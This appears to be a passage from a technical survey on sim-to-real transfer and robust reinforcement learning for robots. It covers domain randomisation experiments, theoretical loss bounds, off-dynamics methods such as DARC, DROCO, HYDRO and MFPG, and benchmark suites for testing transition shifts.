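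A policy without memory has to behave the same way in every simulator. Memory doesn't help in worst-case training with an (s,a)-rectangular set, as explained earlier, but it does help in domain randomisation. Engineers therefore often use a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network has to infer the simulator's parameters from what happens, but the critic can receive them as input because the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

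### Early experiments with arms and hands

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained policies for a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default. They did not train any of the policies on the real arm.

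| Policy | Success in randomised simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomisation is clear, but with so few trials the advantage of the recurrent policy could be partly chance. Some parameters also mattered much more than others. The recurrent policy's success rate fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise. Taping a packet of crisps under the puck, which reduced its friction, made no noticeable difference.

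*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports a harder test, in which a five-fingered hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Each policy had ten trials, scored by the number of successes in a row, up to 50. The median was 13 with all randomisations and 0 with none. Leaving out only the randomisation of physical parameters reduced it to 2, as did leaving out only the added delays, motor slack and random forces. Two policies without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3. With randomisation, reaching the same skill took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three, or 50 hours of computing instead of 1.5.

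### Ranges that grow automatically

The follow-up project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), replaced hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomisation:

1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the other parameters as usual.
3. Measure the policy's performance there over several episodes.
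4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end of the range outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.
5. Keep training on the current ranges, and repeat.

This produces a curriculum that becomes harder as the policy improves. The width of the final range therefore depends on what the policy can handle, and may be wider or narrower than the real world requires. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) has a similar aim but uses a gradient-based search to find a distribution that is wide yet still learnable.

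The researchers first returned to the block task. Their hardware had changed since 2018, which gave an unplanned test of robustness.

| Policy | Median successes on the real hand |
|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original hardware | 13 |
| Same policy, changed hardware | 2 |
| New policy, hand-picked ranges | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training run | 42 |

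In simulation, all of these policies had a median score of 50, the highest possible, so a designer who looked only at simulated results could not have told which policies worked.

For the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials and at least half the scramble in six. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors to report the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, no trial completed the full scramble.

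The researchers also tested whether the policy used its memory to adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, turning the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer at the start of a trial than later, when it took about 4 seconds. Wiping the network's memory halfway through temporarily slowed the turns again, even though the physics had not changed. When the researchers disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never fully regained its earlier performance.

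### Walking robots

Training has since become much faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They varied mass, friction, motor control settings and delay, and pushed the simulated robots at random. The policies then ran on real robots. With more computing power, they used the same approach to train a G1 to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes.

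Companies report similar results. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one policy on thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical parameters, then running it unchanged on ten real robots. That suggests the policy tolerates differences between individual machines, but Figure reported no failure rates. Figure also credits the transfer to a fast controller on the robot that corrects errors in motor force. *FastDSAC* (2026) likewise attributes its success on a real G1 to both its learning algorithm and a mature randomisation pipeline.

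Other walking robots have worked with little or no randomisation of their dynamics. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged robot without it, and the policies worked on the real machine. In simulation, the policies tolerated delays of about 17 milliseconds, while the real delay was usually below 4. One real robot trotted with an extra 10 kg on its back. The controllers were already robust enough to handle the simulator's errors, so they had little need for randomisation.

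The same study found that policies failed to transfer, even with randomised dynamics, if they lacked an estimate of the body's velocity or used very stiff motor control. An earlier project with the same robot model had made similar choices and had needed further adaptation on the robot. That need is therefore as much evidence about controller design as about the gap between simulation and reality.

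In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted the simulator's joint parameters to recorded movements, then transferred policies to three main robots and ten others. They did not randomise those parameters, but they still varied ground friction and pushed the simulated robots. The fitted parameters are properties of the robot that can be measured in advance, while the floor and the pushes vary during use.

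### When theory predicts success

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, derived bounds on how much return a randomised policy can lose compared with the best policy for the real environment. They assume that the real kernel is one of M equally likely simulators, and that training finds the best possible policy with memory. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Over H steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is then at most

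D√(M³H)

Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this bound, so the bound on the loss per step halves. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows even more slowly, as a power of log H, where H is the number of steps. The agent can then work out which simulator matches reality and act accordingly.

Part of the proof is short enough to give here:

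1. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator.
2. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C.
3. Losses are never negative, and each simulator contributes 1/M of the average. The loss in any one simulator is therefore at most MC.

If the simulators are not equally likely, the bound becomes C divided by the probability of the real one, so it is weaker when the real simulator is rarer in training. At the fork, the dry path loses at most 1 point in either simulator, and the slippery simulator has a probability of 0.1. The bound on the randomised policy's loss in the slippery simulator is therefore 1/0.1 = 10, and its actual loss is 2.

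The requirement that the agent can reach any state from any other state rules out permanent damage. Without this requirement, the loss can grow in proportion to H. For example, a robot that breaks when it falls on ice cannot use the fall to learn that the ice is slippery.

With continuous parameters, the chance of drawing the real simulator exactly is zero, so the theory requires a reasonable chance of drawing one close to it. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. If each of the pushing arm's 95 parameters had a 50% chance of landing close enough to its real value, all 95 would be close in about one draw in 4 × 10²⁸. The arm still worked, presumably because the same behaviour succeeds for many combinations of parameters. Worst-case training does not depend on how often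 the real kernel is drawn, as long as its uncertainty set contains that kernel and the algorithm can solve the max-min problem.

### What the ranges leave out

Automatic methods can set the ranges, but a person still has to decide which parameters to vary. Often the missing ones show up only on the real robot. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a G1 robot moved its ankles too stiffly when it first ran the final policy. The researchers then added random bumps to the simulated ground. Fixing the simulator after a failure works well when the failure is as minor as a stiff ankle, but less well when someone is injured.

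Some effects are missing from the simulator. The 2018 hand sometimes got stuck when the block's edge caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand did not have. Randomising mass or friction could not have prepared the policy for that. The hand also failed to turn a sphere more than a few times in a row, perhaps because the researchers had not varied the parameters that govern rolling.

Small errors can also matter if there is a hard safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the randomised policy is unsafe. A similar problem arises at the fork if the robot may fall on at most 5% of trips. If every simulator has a slip probability between 0.049 and 0.05, crossing the ice meets the limit in all of them. If the real probability is 0.051, the robot exceeds the limit, and more training in the same simulators will not reveal this.

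Wide ranges can make the policy too cautious, even though the objective is only an average. If the slip probability at the fork is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.20, its mean is 0.10 and the robot takes the dry path, even when the ice is no worse than in the source.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three sets of randomisation ranges. The typical error in a humanoid's forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ranges and 0.27 with wide ranges. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so the best range width can depend on which part of the task matters most.

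For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters first and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also recommends sampling related parameters jointly, because independent draws produce implausible machines, such as one with a heavy torso but little inertia, which the policy must also learn to control. *BeyondMimic* (2025) credits this kind of targeted randomisation, along with accurate modelling, for its results on a real humanoid. The robot still failed occasionally when its estimate of its own position and motion drifted.

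### Can better simulators replace worst-case methods?

The case for relying on simulators has become stronger. When training takes 15 minutes, engineers can test a policy on the robot, correct the simulator and train again several times in a day. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes reconstructing a real task as a simulation and varying its objects, clutter, physics and camera views. It reports that policies trained only in these simulations carried out complex manipulation tasks on several kinds of real robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware.

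Lee is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can yet simulate a rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine accurately enough to train a robot, and that most economically valuable tasks involve such objects. World Labs' results weaken the general claim that robots cannot learn manipulation in simulation, but they do not show that the method works for all of Lee's examples. The results also come from a company that sells simulation technology.

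A better simulator can make the choice between the two objectives irrelevant. At the fork, for example, the ice is the better route under both once the slip probability is known to stay below 1/15. But even a perfect simulator has to cover a range of conditions, because floors get wet, loads change and motors wear out. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give the bad conditions.

The experiments with real arms and hands mostly compared more randomisation with less and did not include a policy trained on the max-min objective, so they do not show which objective is better. Randomised training also often includes random pushes, which resemble a learned opponent's forces but are not aimed at the policy's weaknesses.

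More computing power helps to find the policy with the best average, but it doesn't make that average more sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose 99% of simulators have a slip probability of 0.05, and the other 1% have a slip probability of 0.50, where the ice is worth −20. The average for the ice is still 6.73, so a robot that decides once will take it however long it trains. Memory helps only if the robot can recognise the bad ice before crossing it. Averaging over only the worst tenth of simulators lowers the ice's value to 4.3, so the robot takes the dry path. The designer could also keep the plain average but draw the bad simulators more often than they are expected to occur. Raising their share from 1% to 4% is enough to make the robot choose the dry path.

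## What can a little data from the target environment add?

Most of the methods described so far prepare a policy for the target without observing it. Data from the target can show in which direction the target differs from the source. Without that information, a ball around the source has to extend far enough in every direction to contain the target, wherever it lies.

Suppose the slip probability on the ice is 0.10 in the source simulator but only 0.04 in the target. The designer uses total variation sets and wants to allow for a further change of 0.01 on each path. On the ice, a set centred on the source then needs a radius of 0.07, so it also contains a slip probability of 0.17.

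| Centre of the set | Radius on ice | Icy path, worst case | Dry path, worst case | Choice | Return in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.07 | −0.2 | 5.4 | dry | 6 |
| Target | 0.01 | 7 | 5.4 | icy | 7.6 |

### Estimating the target's kernel

The designer doesn't know the target's kernel, but can centre the set on an estimate of it, as Awad and colleagues do. For each state and action, they choose the distribution q that maximises

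Σₛ′ N(s′) log q(s′)

where N(s′) is the number of times s′ followed in the target data. What they know about the target's relation to the source, called side information, limits which distributions q may be. It can take several forms:

- **Distance:** q lies within a given total variation or Wasserstein distance of the source's distribution. Known limits on friction or payload can supply such a bound.
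- **Moments:** the average of some feature, such as speed, differs from its source average by at most a given amount.
- **Density ratio:** no next state is more than B times as likely as in the source.
- **Shared parameters:** the two kernels follow the same formula and differ in only a few of its parameters.

If the data contain no example of a state-action pair, the estimate defaults to the source's distribution or a uniform one. Robust value iteration then uses a total variation ball around the estimate.

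With the usual slip probabilities of 0.05 in the source and 0.10 in the target, the robot might fall twice in ten crossings of the target's ice. The counts alone give a slip probability of 0.20, which would make the ice worth −2. If the designer knows that falls are at most twice as likely as in the source, the estimate drops to 0.10, which happens to be correct. But this bound can't correct an estimate that is too low. There is a 35% chance that the robot doesn't fall in ten crossings, in which case the estimate is 0 and the ice appears to be worth 10.

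Let δ be the largest total variation error of the estimate over all states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, Awad and colleagues prove that the learned policy's robust value in the target is within

4δ / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this is 4 on a scale that goes up to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the highest possible return unless δ is below 0.0025. For shared parameters, they also prove that the loss shrinks roughly as √(d₀/n), where d₀ is the number of parameters that differ and n is the number of samples per state and action. In their test on Cartpole, this structure reduced the number of parameters from four to two, so the same bound needs half as much data.

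The experiments covered six small tasks, with radii of 0 and 0.1 and 20 runs each. On Cartpole, side information clearly improved performance in the target, and the best version outperformed methods that used target data alone or reweighted source data. A source-centred set large enough to cover the target did poorly. However, the researchers computed the side information from the true difference between source and target, which a designer would not know. The most successful version received a separate density-ratio bound for every next state, which gave it a lot of information about the target. The data also covered states and actions uniformly, which is hard to arrange with a real robot.

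### Fitting the simulator to the target

Engineers can also fit a simulator's physical parameters to measurements from the target, as Bjelonic and colleagues did with recorded movements. This method is called system identification, and *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) describes it as perhaps the most established way to adapt to new dynamics.

Fitting a few parameters can take much less data than estimating every transition separately. Suppose a building has 100 patches of ice that all share one slip probability of 0.10, and the robot crosses each patch ten times. An estimate for one patch from its own ten crossings has a standard error of 0.095, almost as large as the probability itself. Pooling all 1,000 crossings reduces the standard error to 0.0095.

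The saving depends on the simulator having the right parameters. If half the patches are in the sun, the pooled estimate may be wrong for all of them, and more crossings won't correct it. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) includes a method, HyMOPO, that can be used without knowing which parameters are wrong. It runs the simulator on each recorded observation and action, and learns the difference between the predicted and recorded outcomes. If the simulator predicts that a robot stops after 1.0 metre and it actually stops after 1.3, the learned correction is 0.3 metres. The correction can cover effects that the simulator leaves out, but it has to be extrapolated to states far from the recorded ones.

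### Correcting the reward instead of the simulator

Eysenbach and colleagues proposed DARC, an algorithm that changes the reward and leaves the simulator as it is. It penalises the agent for relying on transitions that would be less likely in the target than in the simulator. DARC started much of the recent work on off-dynamics RL, in which an agent learns for the target mainly from source experience.

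The derivation starts from two distributions over trajectories. The desired one uses the target's dynamics and makes trajectories with high returns more likely:

p(τ) ∝ Πₜ P_target(s′|s,a) exp(r)

The agent's practice in the source produces the other one:

q(τ) = Πₜ P_source(s′|s,a) π(a|s)

Both leave out the starting state, whose distribution is the same in the two environments. The agent should make q as close as possible to p, as measured by the KL divergence D(q‖p):

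1. D(q‖p) is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories from the source.
2. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Apart from a constant, each step contributes log P_source + log π − log P_target − r.
3. Minimising this average is the same as maximising the average, in the source, of the sum over steps of r + Δr − log π(a|s), where

Δr = log P_target(s′|s,a) − log P_source(s′|s,a)

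The term −log π is an entropy bonus, and Δr is the reward correction. For the icy path it is log(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 if the robot stays up and log(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 if it slips. The slip receives a positive correction because it is more common in the target. On average over source trips, the correction is

0.95 × (−0.054) + 0.05 × 0.693 = −0.0167

which is minus the KL divergence from source to target. This average can never be positive, so an action loses more reward the more its dynamics differ between the two environments.

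In practice, neither probability is available, so DARC estimates their ratio with two classifiers trained to distinguish source data from target data. One classifier takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. The correction is the difference between the two classifiers' log-odds.

Suppose the classifiers train on 1,000 source crossings, including 50 falls, and 100 target crossings, including 10 falls. The odds that a fall came from the target are 10 to 50, or 0.2. The odds for any crossing are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. The ratio of these odds is 2, and its logarithm, 0.693, is the right correction for a fall. With only the first classifier, the correction would be log 0.2, or about −1.6, mainly because there is more source data.

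### What the correction can miss

At the fork, the robot still prefers the ice because the correction is too small. After correction, the ice is worth 7 − 0.0167 = 6.98 in the source, compared with 6 for the dry path, although it is worth only 4 in the target. DARC's correction depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how much that change reduces the return. Dividing all rewards by 100 makes the correction count for more and puts the dry path slightly ahead, at 0.06 against 0.053. But the entropy bonus then outweighs both, and the robot chooses almost at random.

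Importance weighting would get this example right. It multiplies each source outcome by P_target/P_source, which is 2 for a fall and 0.947 for a safe crossing:

0.95 × 0.947 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 × 50 = 4

This is the icy path's true value in the target environment. But Eysenbach and colleagues note that such weights are often numerically unstable, and importance weighting performed poorly in their experiments.

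DARC works better when the target rules out something that the source allows. If a wall blocks a route in the target, DARC gives a very large penalty for moving along that route in the source. In three of the four main tasks, a joint that worked in the source was disabled in the target. These tasks used a simulated arm, a two-legged "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The fourth task put an obstacle behind the cheetah. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of an agent trained directly in the target, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. Ordinary fine-tuning in the target did as well as DARC on two tasks.

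In another test, a humanoid robot received no task reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, but target episodes ended when the robot fell. DARC learned to keep the robot standing for nearly the whole episode, because continuing after a fall was possible only in the source.

DARC's guarantee requires that every transition that can occur in the target also be possible in the source, and that the best policy for the target earn a similar return in the source. Eysenbach and colleagues add that the source must be random enough, which designers can usually arrange by adding noise.

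### Filtering and weighting recorded data

In cross-domain offline RL, the agent cannot practise in either environment and learns from two fixed datasets, usually a large one from the source and a small one from the target. Some methods apply a DARC-style reward correction to the source data. Others filter out source transitions that do not fit the target, using measures such as mutual information or optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance.

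Filtering and weighting correct different kinds of shift. The earlier log of 2,000 source trips over the ice contains 100 falls, which gives an estimated slip probability of 0.05. Falls and safe crossings both occur in the target too, so a filter that removes only impossible transitions keeps the whole log and leaves the estimate unchanged. Weighting the falls by 2 and the safe crossings by 0.947 gives the equivalent of 200 falls and 1,800 safe crossings, which matches the target's slip probability of 0.10. If the source log instead contains trips over a bridge that has since closed, a filter can remove them.

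A source transition can also match the target dynamics perfectly but be of little use, for example if it records a robot standing still. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) therefore selects source data by value as well as by dynamics.

### When the target changes after transfer

A policy adapted to the target can still fail if the target changes later, for example as a robot's motors wear out. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Hopper in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*. They trained a policy by filtering source data with mutual information, then restricted the joints' range of movement in the target. The policy's score fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and by 72.4% under a hard one. With only a tenth of the target data, the losses were larger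 at every level of restriction.

Their method, DROCO, uses ordinary Bellman updates for target data and cautious ones for source data:

1. Train several models of the target's dynamics on the target data.
2. For each source transition, let every model predict the next state in the target, and find the lowest value among these predictions.
3. Lower the value of the recorded next state towards this minimum. A coefficient β sets how far: 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 moves it all the way.
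4. Limit the influence of very large errors, since some of the predictions will be poor.

The minimum in step 2 can be too pessimistic. Suppose five models each correctly estimate a 0.10 probability of slipping on the target's ice, and each predicts one crossing. There is a 41% chance that at least one predicts a fall, so with β = 1 the average estimated value is 0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 50 = −14.6, while the true value is 4. Qiao and colleagues found that β should usually be at most 1, but the best setting varied from 0.1 to 1.0 between two tasks.

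They compared DROCO with six other methods on 16 pairs of datasets in which the source robot's joints had a restricted range. The scores below are totals over the 16 pairs, measured in the unchanged target environment.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| DROCO | 1,105 |
| OTDF (filter, optimal transport) | 970 |
| IGDF (filter, mutual information) | 964 |
| IQL on merged data | 925 |
| DARA (reward correction) | 923 |
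| CQL on merged data | 790 |
| BOSA (restricts learning to supported transitions) | 775 |

IQL and CQL are standard methods for fixed datasets and do not correct for the shift in dynamics. Running IQL on the merged datasets worked as well as one method designed for this setting and better than another, so correcting for the shift does not always help.

DROCO's score also fell less when the target changed. In one test on the half cheetah, a mild joint restriction lowered DROCO's score by 19% and lowered the scores of OTDF and IGDF by more than half each. When the researchers changed the shape of the robot's body, DROCO's score fell by 42%. They attribute this larger drop to the source data, which included restricted joints but no changes in body shape.

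### A simulator that resembles the worst case

*Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRO, which also prepares for changes after transfer, but combines a small target dataset with a simulator the agent can use freely. HYDRO aims for a high robust value over a total variation set around the target, so the simulator closest to the target is not necessarily the most useful. If the target's slip probability is 0.05 and the set allows it to rise to 0.10, a simulator with a slip probability of 0.10 gives the agent direct experience of the worst case on the ice.

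HYDRO builds on RFQI, the robust method for fixed datasets described earlier. It trains several dynamics models on the target data and discards simulator transitions for which the models' predictions differ too much. From the rest, it favours transitions whose outcome has a value close to the estimated worst case. HYDRO applies a robust Bellman update to the target data and an ordinary one to these simulator transitions, because their outcomes already approximate the worst case.

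Le Pham Van and colleagues used 100,000 transitions from the target environment (a tenth of the standard dataset) and a simulator with one altered body part. The table gives mean returns over a range of changes to the target, with 30 seeds. PQL is a non-robust method for fixed datasets. H2O corrects simulator data with importance weights but does not account for further shifts.

| Change to the target | HYDRO | RFQI | PQL | H2O | RFQI, full dataset |
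|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, joint stiffness | 4,781 | 4,016 | 3,644 | 1,710 | 5,332 |
| HalfCheetah, motor range | 4,399 | 4,264 | 3,508 | 2,431 | 4,866 |
| Walker, gravity | 3,273 | 3,062 | 2,865 | 701 | 3,150 |
| Walker, joint stiffness | 2,790 | 2,056 | 2,710 | 733 | 2,871 |
| Hopper, gravity | 1,551 | 1,374 | 920 | 466 | 1,316 |
| Hopper, joint stiffness | 1,814 | 1,769 | 1,823 | 1,187 | 1,804 |

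HYDRO beat RFQI on the same target data by 3% to 36%. The largest gain is weaker evidence for HYDRO than it appears, because PQL, which uses neither robust training nor a simulator, nearly matched HYDRO in that case. H2O did worst in every row, which the researchers attribute to the lack of target data. On HalfCheetah, adding unselected simulator data to RFQI did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it compared with using the small target dataset alone.

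### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

All these methods let source data influence what the policy learns, so a wrong correction can make the policy worse. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulator a smaller role. Its method, multi-fidelity policy gradients (MFPG), learns from target trajectories and uses the simulator only to reduce the variance of the gradient estimates.

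A policy gradient is the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise its return most. An estimate from a few trajectories is very noisy. MFPG replaces each target measurement X with

Z = X + c(Y − m)

where Y is the same measurement in a paired simulator trajectory and m is the simulator's long-run average. The average of Y − m is zero, so Z has the same average as X however inaccurate the simulator is.

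Suppose a batch of target trips earns 3 on average. The paired simulator trips earn 6 on average, which is 1 below the simulator's long-run average of 7. This suggests that the robot's random choices in this batch were worse than usual. With c = −1, the method raises the estimate of the target's average from 3 to 4.

Each pair starts in the same state and uses the same random numbers to select actions, but chance events in the two environments are independent. A larger, separate batch of simulator trajectories, with up to 100 times as much data as the target batch, provides the estimate of m. If k is the correlation between X and Y, the best choice of c multiplies the variance by 1 − k². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and 0.5 leaves 75%. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so the method can still work when the simulator's reward is the exact opposite of the target's,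 as another experiment confirmed.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and regardless of the size of the shift, MFPG converges to a policy that no small change to its parameters can improve in the target environment. A policy with very different parameters may still perform better. A higher correlation makes convergence faster.

They compared MFPG with DARC and with PAR, which adjusts rewards according to the mismatch in a learned representation of the states. The main tests changed gravity for Hopper and friction for Walker and HalfCheetah, each to five levels between half and five times the source value, with 20 seeds. In all eight Hopper and Walker settings where gravity or friction changed by at most a factor of two, MFPG was significantly better than training on target data alone. No other method was as consistent, though DARC and PAR sometimes earned more when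 the simulator was very helpful.

On HalfCheetah, the simulator data tended to hurt performance. DARC did significantly worse than target-only training even under mild and moderate shifts. PAR gave the best results there, but only after being tuned separately for each task, and it failed badly at five times the friction. MFPG did about as well as target-only training under the smaller shifts and became unstable at the largest one, possibly because its estimate of c was noisy.

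Liu and colleagues also counted collapses, meaning cases where a method's median final return was less than half that of target-only training. The additional settings used only five seeds.

| Method | Collapses in 15 main settings | Collapses in 24 further settings |
|---|---|---|
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Simulator data only | 5 | 8 |

DARC collapsed almost as often as training that ignored the shift. Liu and colleagues ran DARC and PAR with REINFORCE, a simpler learning algorithm than the one both originally used, so the original versions might do better or worse. MFPG also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Each update used only 100 target samples, but training continued for up to a million target steps, which would be a lot for a real robot.

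### When target data are missing, scarce or out of date

A support shift is a problem for any method that learns from source transitions. Awad and colleagues' density-ratio bound rules out next states that never occur in the source, unless the designer first gives them a small probability there. DARC succeeded on the obstacle task even though the source had no obstacle, presumably because a good policy avoids the obstacle anyway. But if the best route in the target depends on a ramp that the source lacks, training in the source cannot teach the robot to use it. MFPG can learn about the ramp from its target trajectories, but the simulator may then be of little help.

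Any correction estimated from too little target data reflects the errors of that sample. DARC's classifiers overfitted to the few target transitions until Eysenbach and colleagues added noise to the classifiers' inputs. Rare events need the most data, but the first fall observed in the target environment may be the accident the designer wanted to prevent.

If the target keeps changing, even a large dataset can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the slip probability rises steadily from 0.04 to 0.08 over a winter while the robot records its crossings. At the average of 0.06, the ice is worth 6.4 and is the better choice. By the end of the winter, however, it is worth only 5.2, and the dry path is better. More crossings over the same winter would make the estimate of 0.06 more precise but no closer to 0.08. An uncertainty set centred on the average needs a radius of at least 0.02 on the ice to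 cover the end of the winter, and a larger one if the ice is still getting worse. Giving recent crossings more weight brings the estimate closer to the current slip probability, but leaves less data to estimate it from.

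## How are transition shifts simulated for testing?

Few researchers can test a policy in many different real environments, so most change something in the simulator where the policy trained and use the modified version as the target environment. They then know exactly what changed and can repeat the change for every method. Many of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator that reads each robot's body parts, joints and motors from a text file.

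### Ways to alter a simulator

The simplest method is to scale a physical parameter. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to halve gravity for the simulated half cheetah by changing one number in the simulator's file from −9.81 to −4.905. A tester can also resize a limb, or imitate a broken joint by narrowing its range of motion. If the change stays fixed, the altered simulator has one transition kernel, which is a single point in a parameter set.

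The transition kernel of a modified simulator usually lies outside the balls around the nominal kernel that are used in robust RL theory. In a deterministic simulator, any change to the next state gives a total variation distance of 1, because all the probability moves to a different state. By this measure, raising gravity by 1% is as large a shift as multiplying it by five. Chen and colleagues trained RFQI with total variation radii of 0.3 to 0.5 and tested it under altered gravity, so the test dynamics fell outside the set it was trained for.

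The Wasserstein distance grows with the shift, but it can give a steady shift and a random one the same size. In Hopper, where a control step lasts 8 milliseconds, 10% more gravity changes the robot's vertical speed by an extra 0.008 metres per second in each step in the air. Another of Chen and colleagues' tests adds random noise to every next state, which also changes the vertical speed by 0.008 metres per second on average. After 25 steps in the air, the extra gravity has changed the speed by 0.20 metres per second, while the noise has typically changed it by only 0.05 because it partly cancels out.

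A tester can also push the robot. A constant force gives a single transition kernel, but a push on a timer does not, because the same state and action then have different results at different times. The same is true of motors that weaken during an episode. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, motor strength drops steadily to 80% over 1,000 steps. If the robot falls over after 200 steps, motor strength has only dropped to 96%, so a policy that fails early is never tested on the weakest motors.

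To delay actions, the program keeps recent commands in a queue and executes an older one. To delay sensor readings, it can interpolate between recorded states, which allows a delay of 4 milliseconds even when states are recorded every 8 milliseconds.

All of these changes apply everywhere in the environment. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead leaves the target unchanged and perturbs the source data with a strength that varies by region. This variation comes closer to a rectangular set, which allows a different shift in every state.

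| Construction | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|
| Fixed change to a parameter or the body | one kernel |
| Constant force, or one that depends only on the state | one kernel |
| Random noise on the next state | one kernel, with next states that the source rules out |
| Fixed action delay | one kernel, if the state includes the queued actions |
| Timed pushes, weakening motors | a sequence of kernels |
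| New parameters in each episode | a distribution over kernels |
| Search for the most damaging fixed setting | the worst kernel found, not necessarily the worst in the set |
| Noise on the sensors | none, since the kernel stays the same |

### The main test suites

Many researchers test their methods on shifts they built themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Several benchmark suites now provide shared tests.

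*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) stays closest to the worst-case formulation. Its suite has six MuJoCo tasks with predefined parameter sets that vary up to three quantities at once. The largest Hopper set covers floor friction and torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0, and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0. The software runs the trained policy at every point on a uniform grid over the set, which gives average and worst-case performance. Other sets include forces on chosen body parts.

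The standard Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53, and every torso in this set is at least 15% lighter. The set therefore doesn't cover added mass, such as a payload.

In RRLS, one friction value applies to the whole floor, so the uncertainty sets are not rectangular. A policy trained against an opponent that changes the physics at every step may therefore not be the best one for fixed physics. Zouitine and colleagues test policies separately under fixed and changing physics. In the tests with changing physics, each policy faces the opponent it trained with, so the scores of two methods are not comparable if one opponent had more power than the other.

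*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance. Its suite has over sixty tasks, including some with safety limits and some with several agents. A "disruptor" can alter what the agent observes, the action it executes or the environment itself, at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. The disturbance can be random noise, a change to the robot or workspace, or an attack. In one task, a second robot arm obstructs the first. Another attack uses a large language model, which receives the task description, current state and reward, and returns a false state for the agent to act on. Only some of these tests change the transition kernel, so an overall score on the suite doesn't measure robustness to kernel shifts alone.

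*RobustRLlib*, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, describes every shift with the same seven fields. For the weakening motors, they are:

- **Source:** dynamics
- **Factor:** motor strength
- **Mode:** changing over time
- **Magnitude:** 0.8 times the normal value
- **Resampling rule:** none, because nothing is random
- **Schedule:** a steady fall over 1,000 steps
- **Seed:** the number that makes any random draws repeatable

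The library evaluates policies in 273 settings. Of these, 220 change one factor at a time, at four levels ordered by distance from the normal value. Another 44 compare different kinds of disturbance on Hopper, and the rest include combined shifts.

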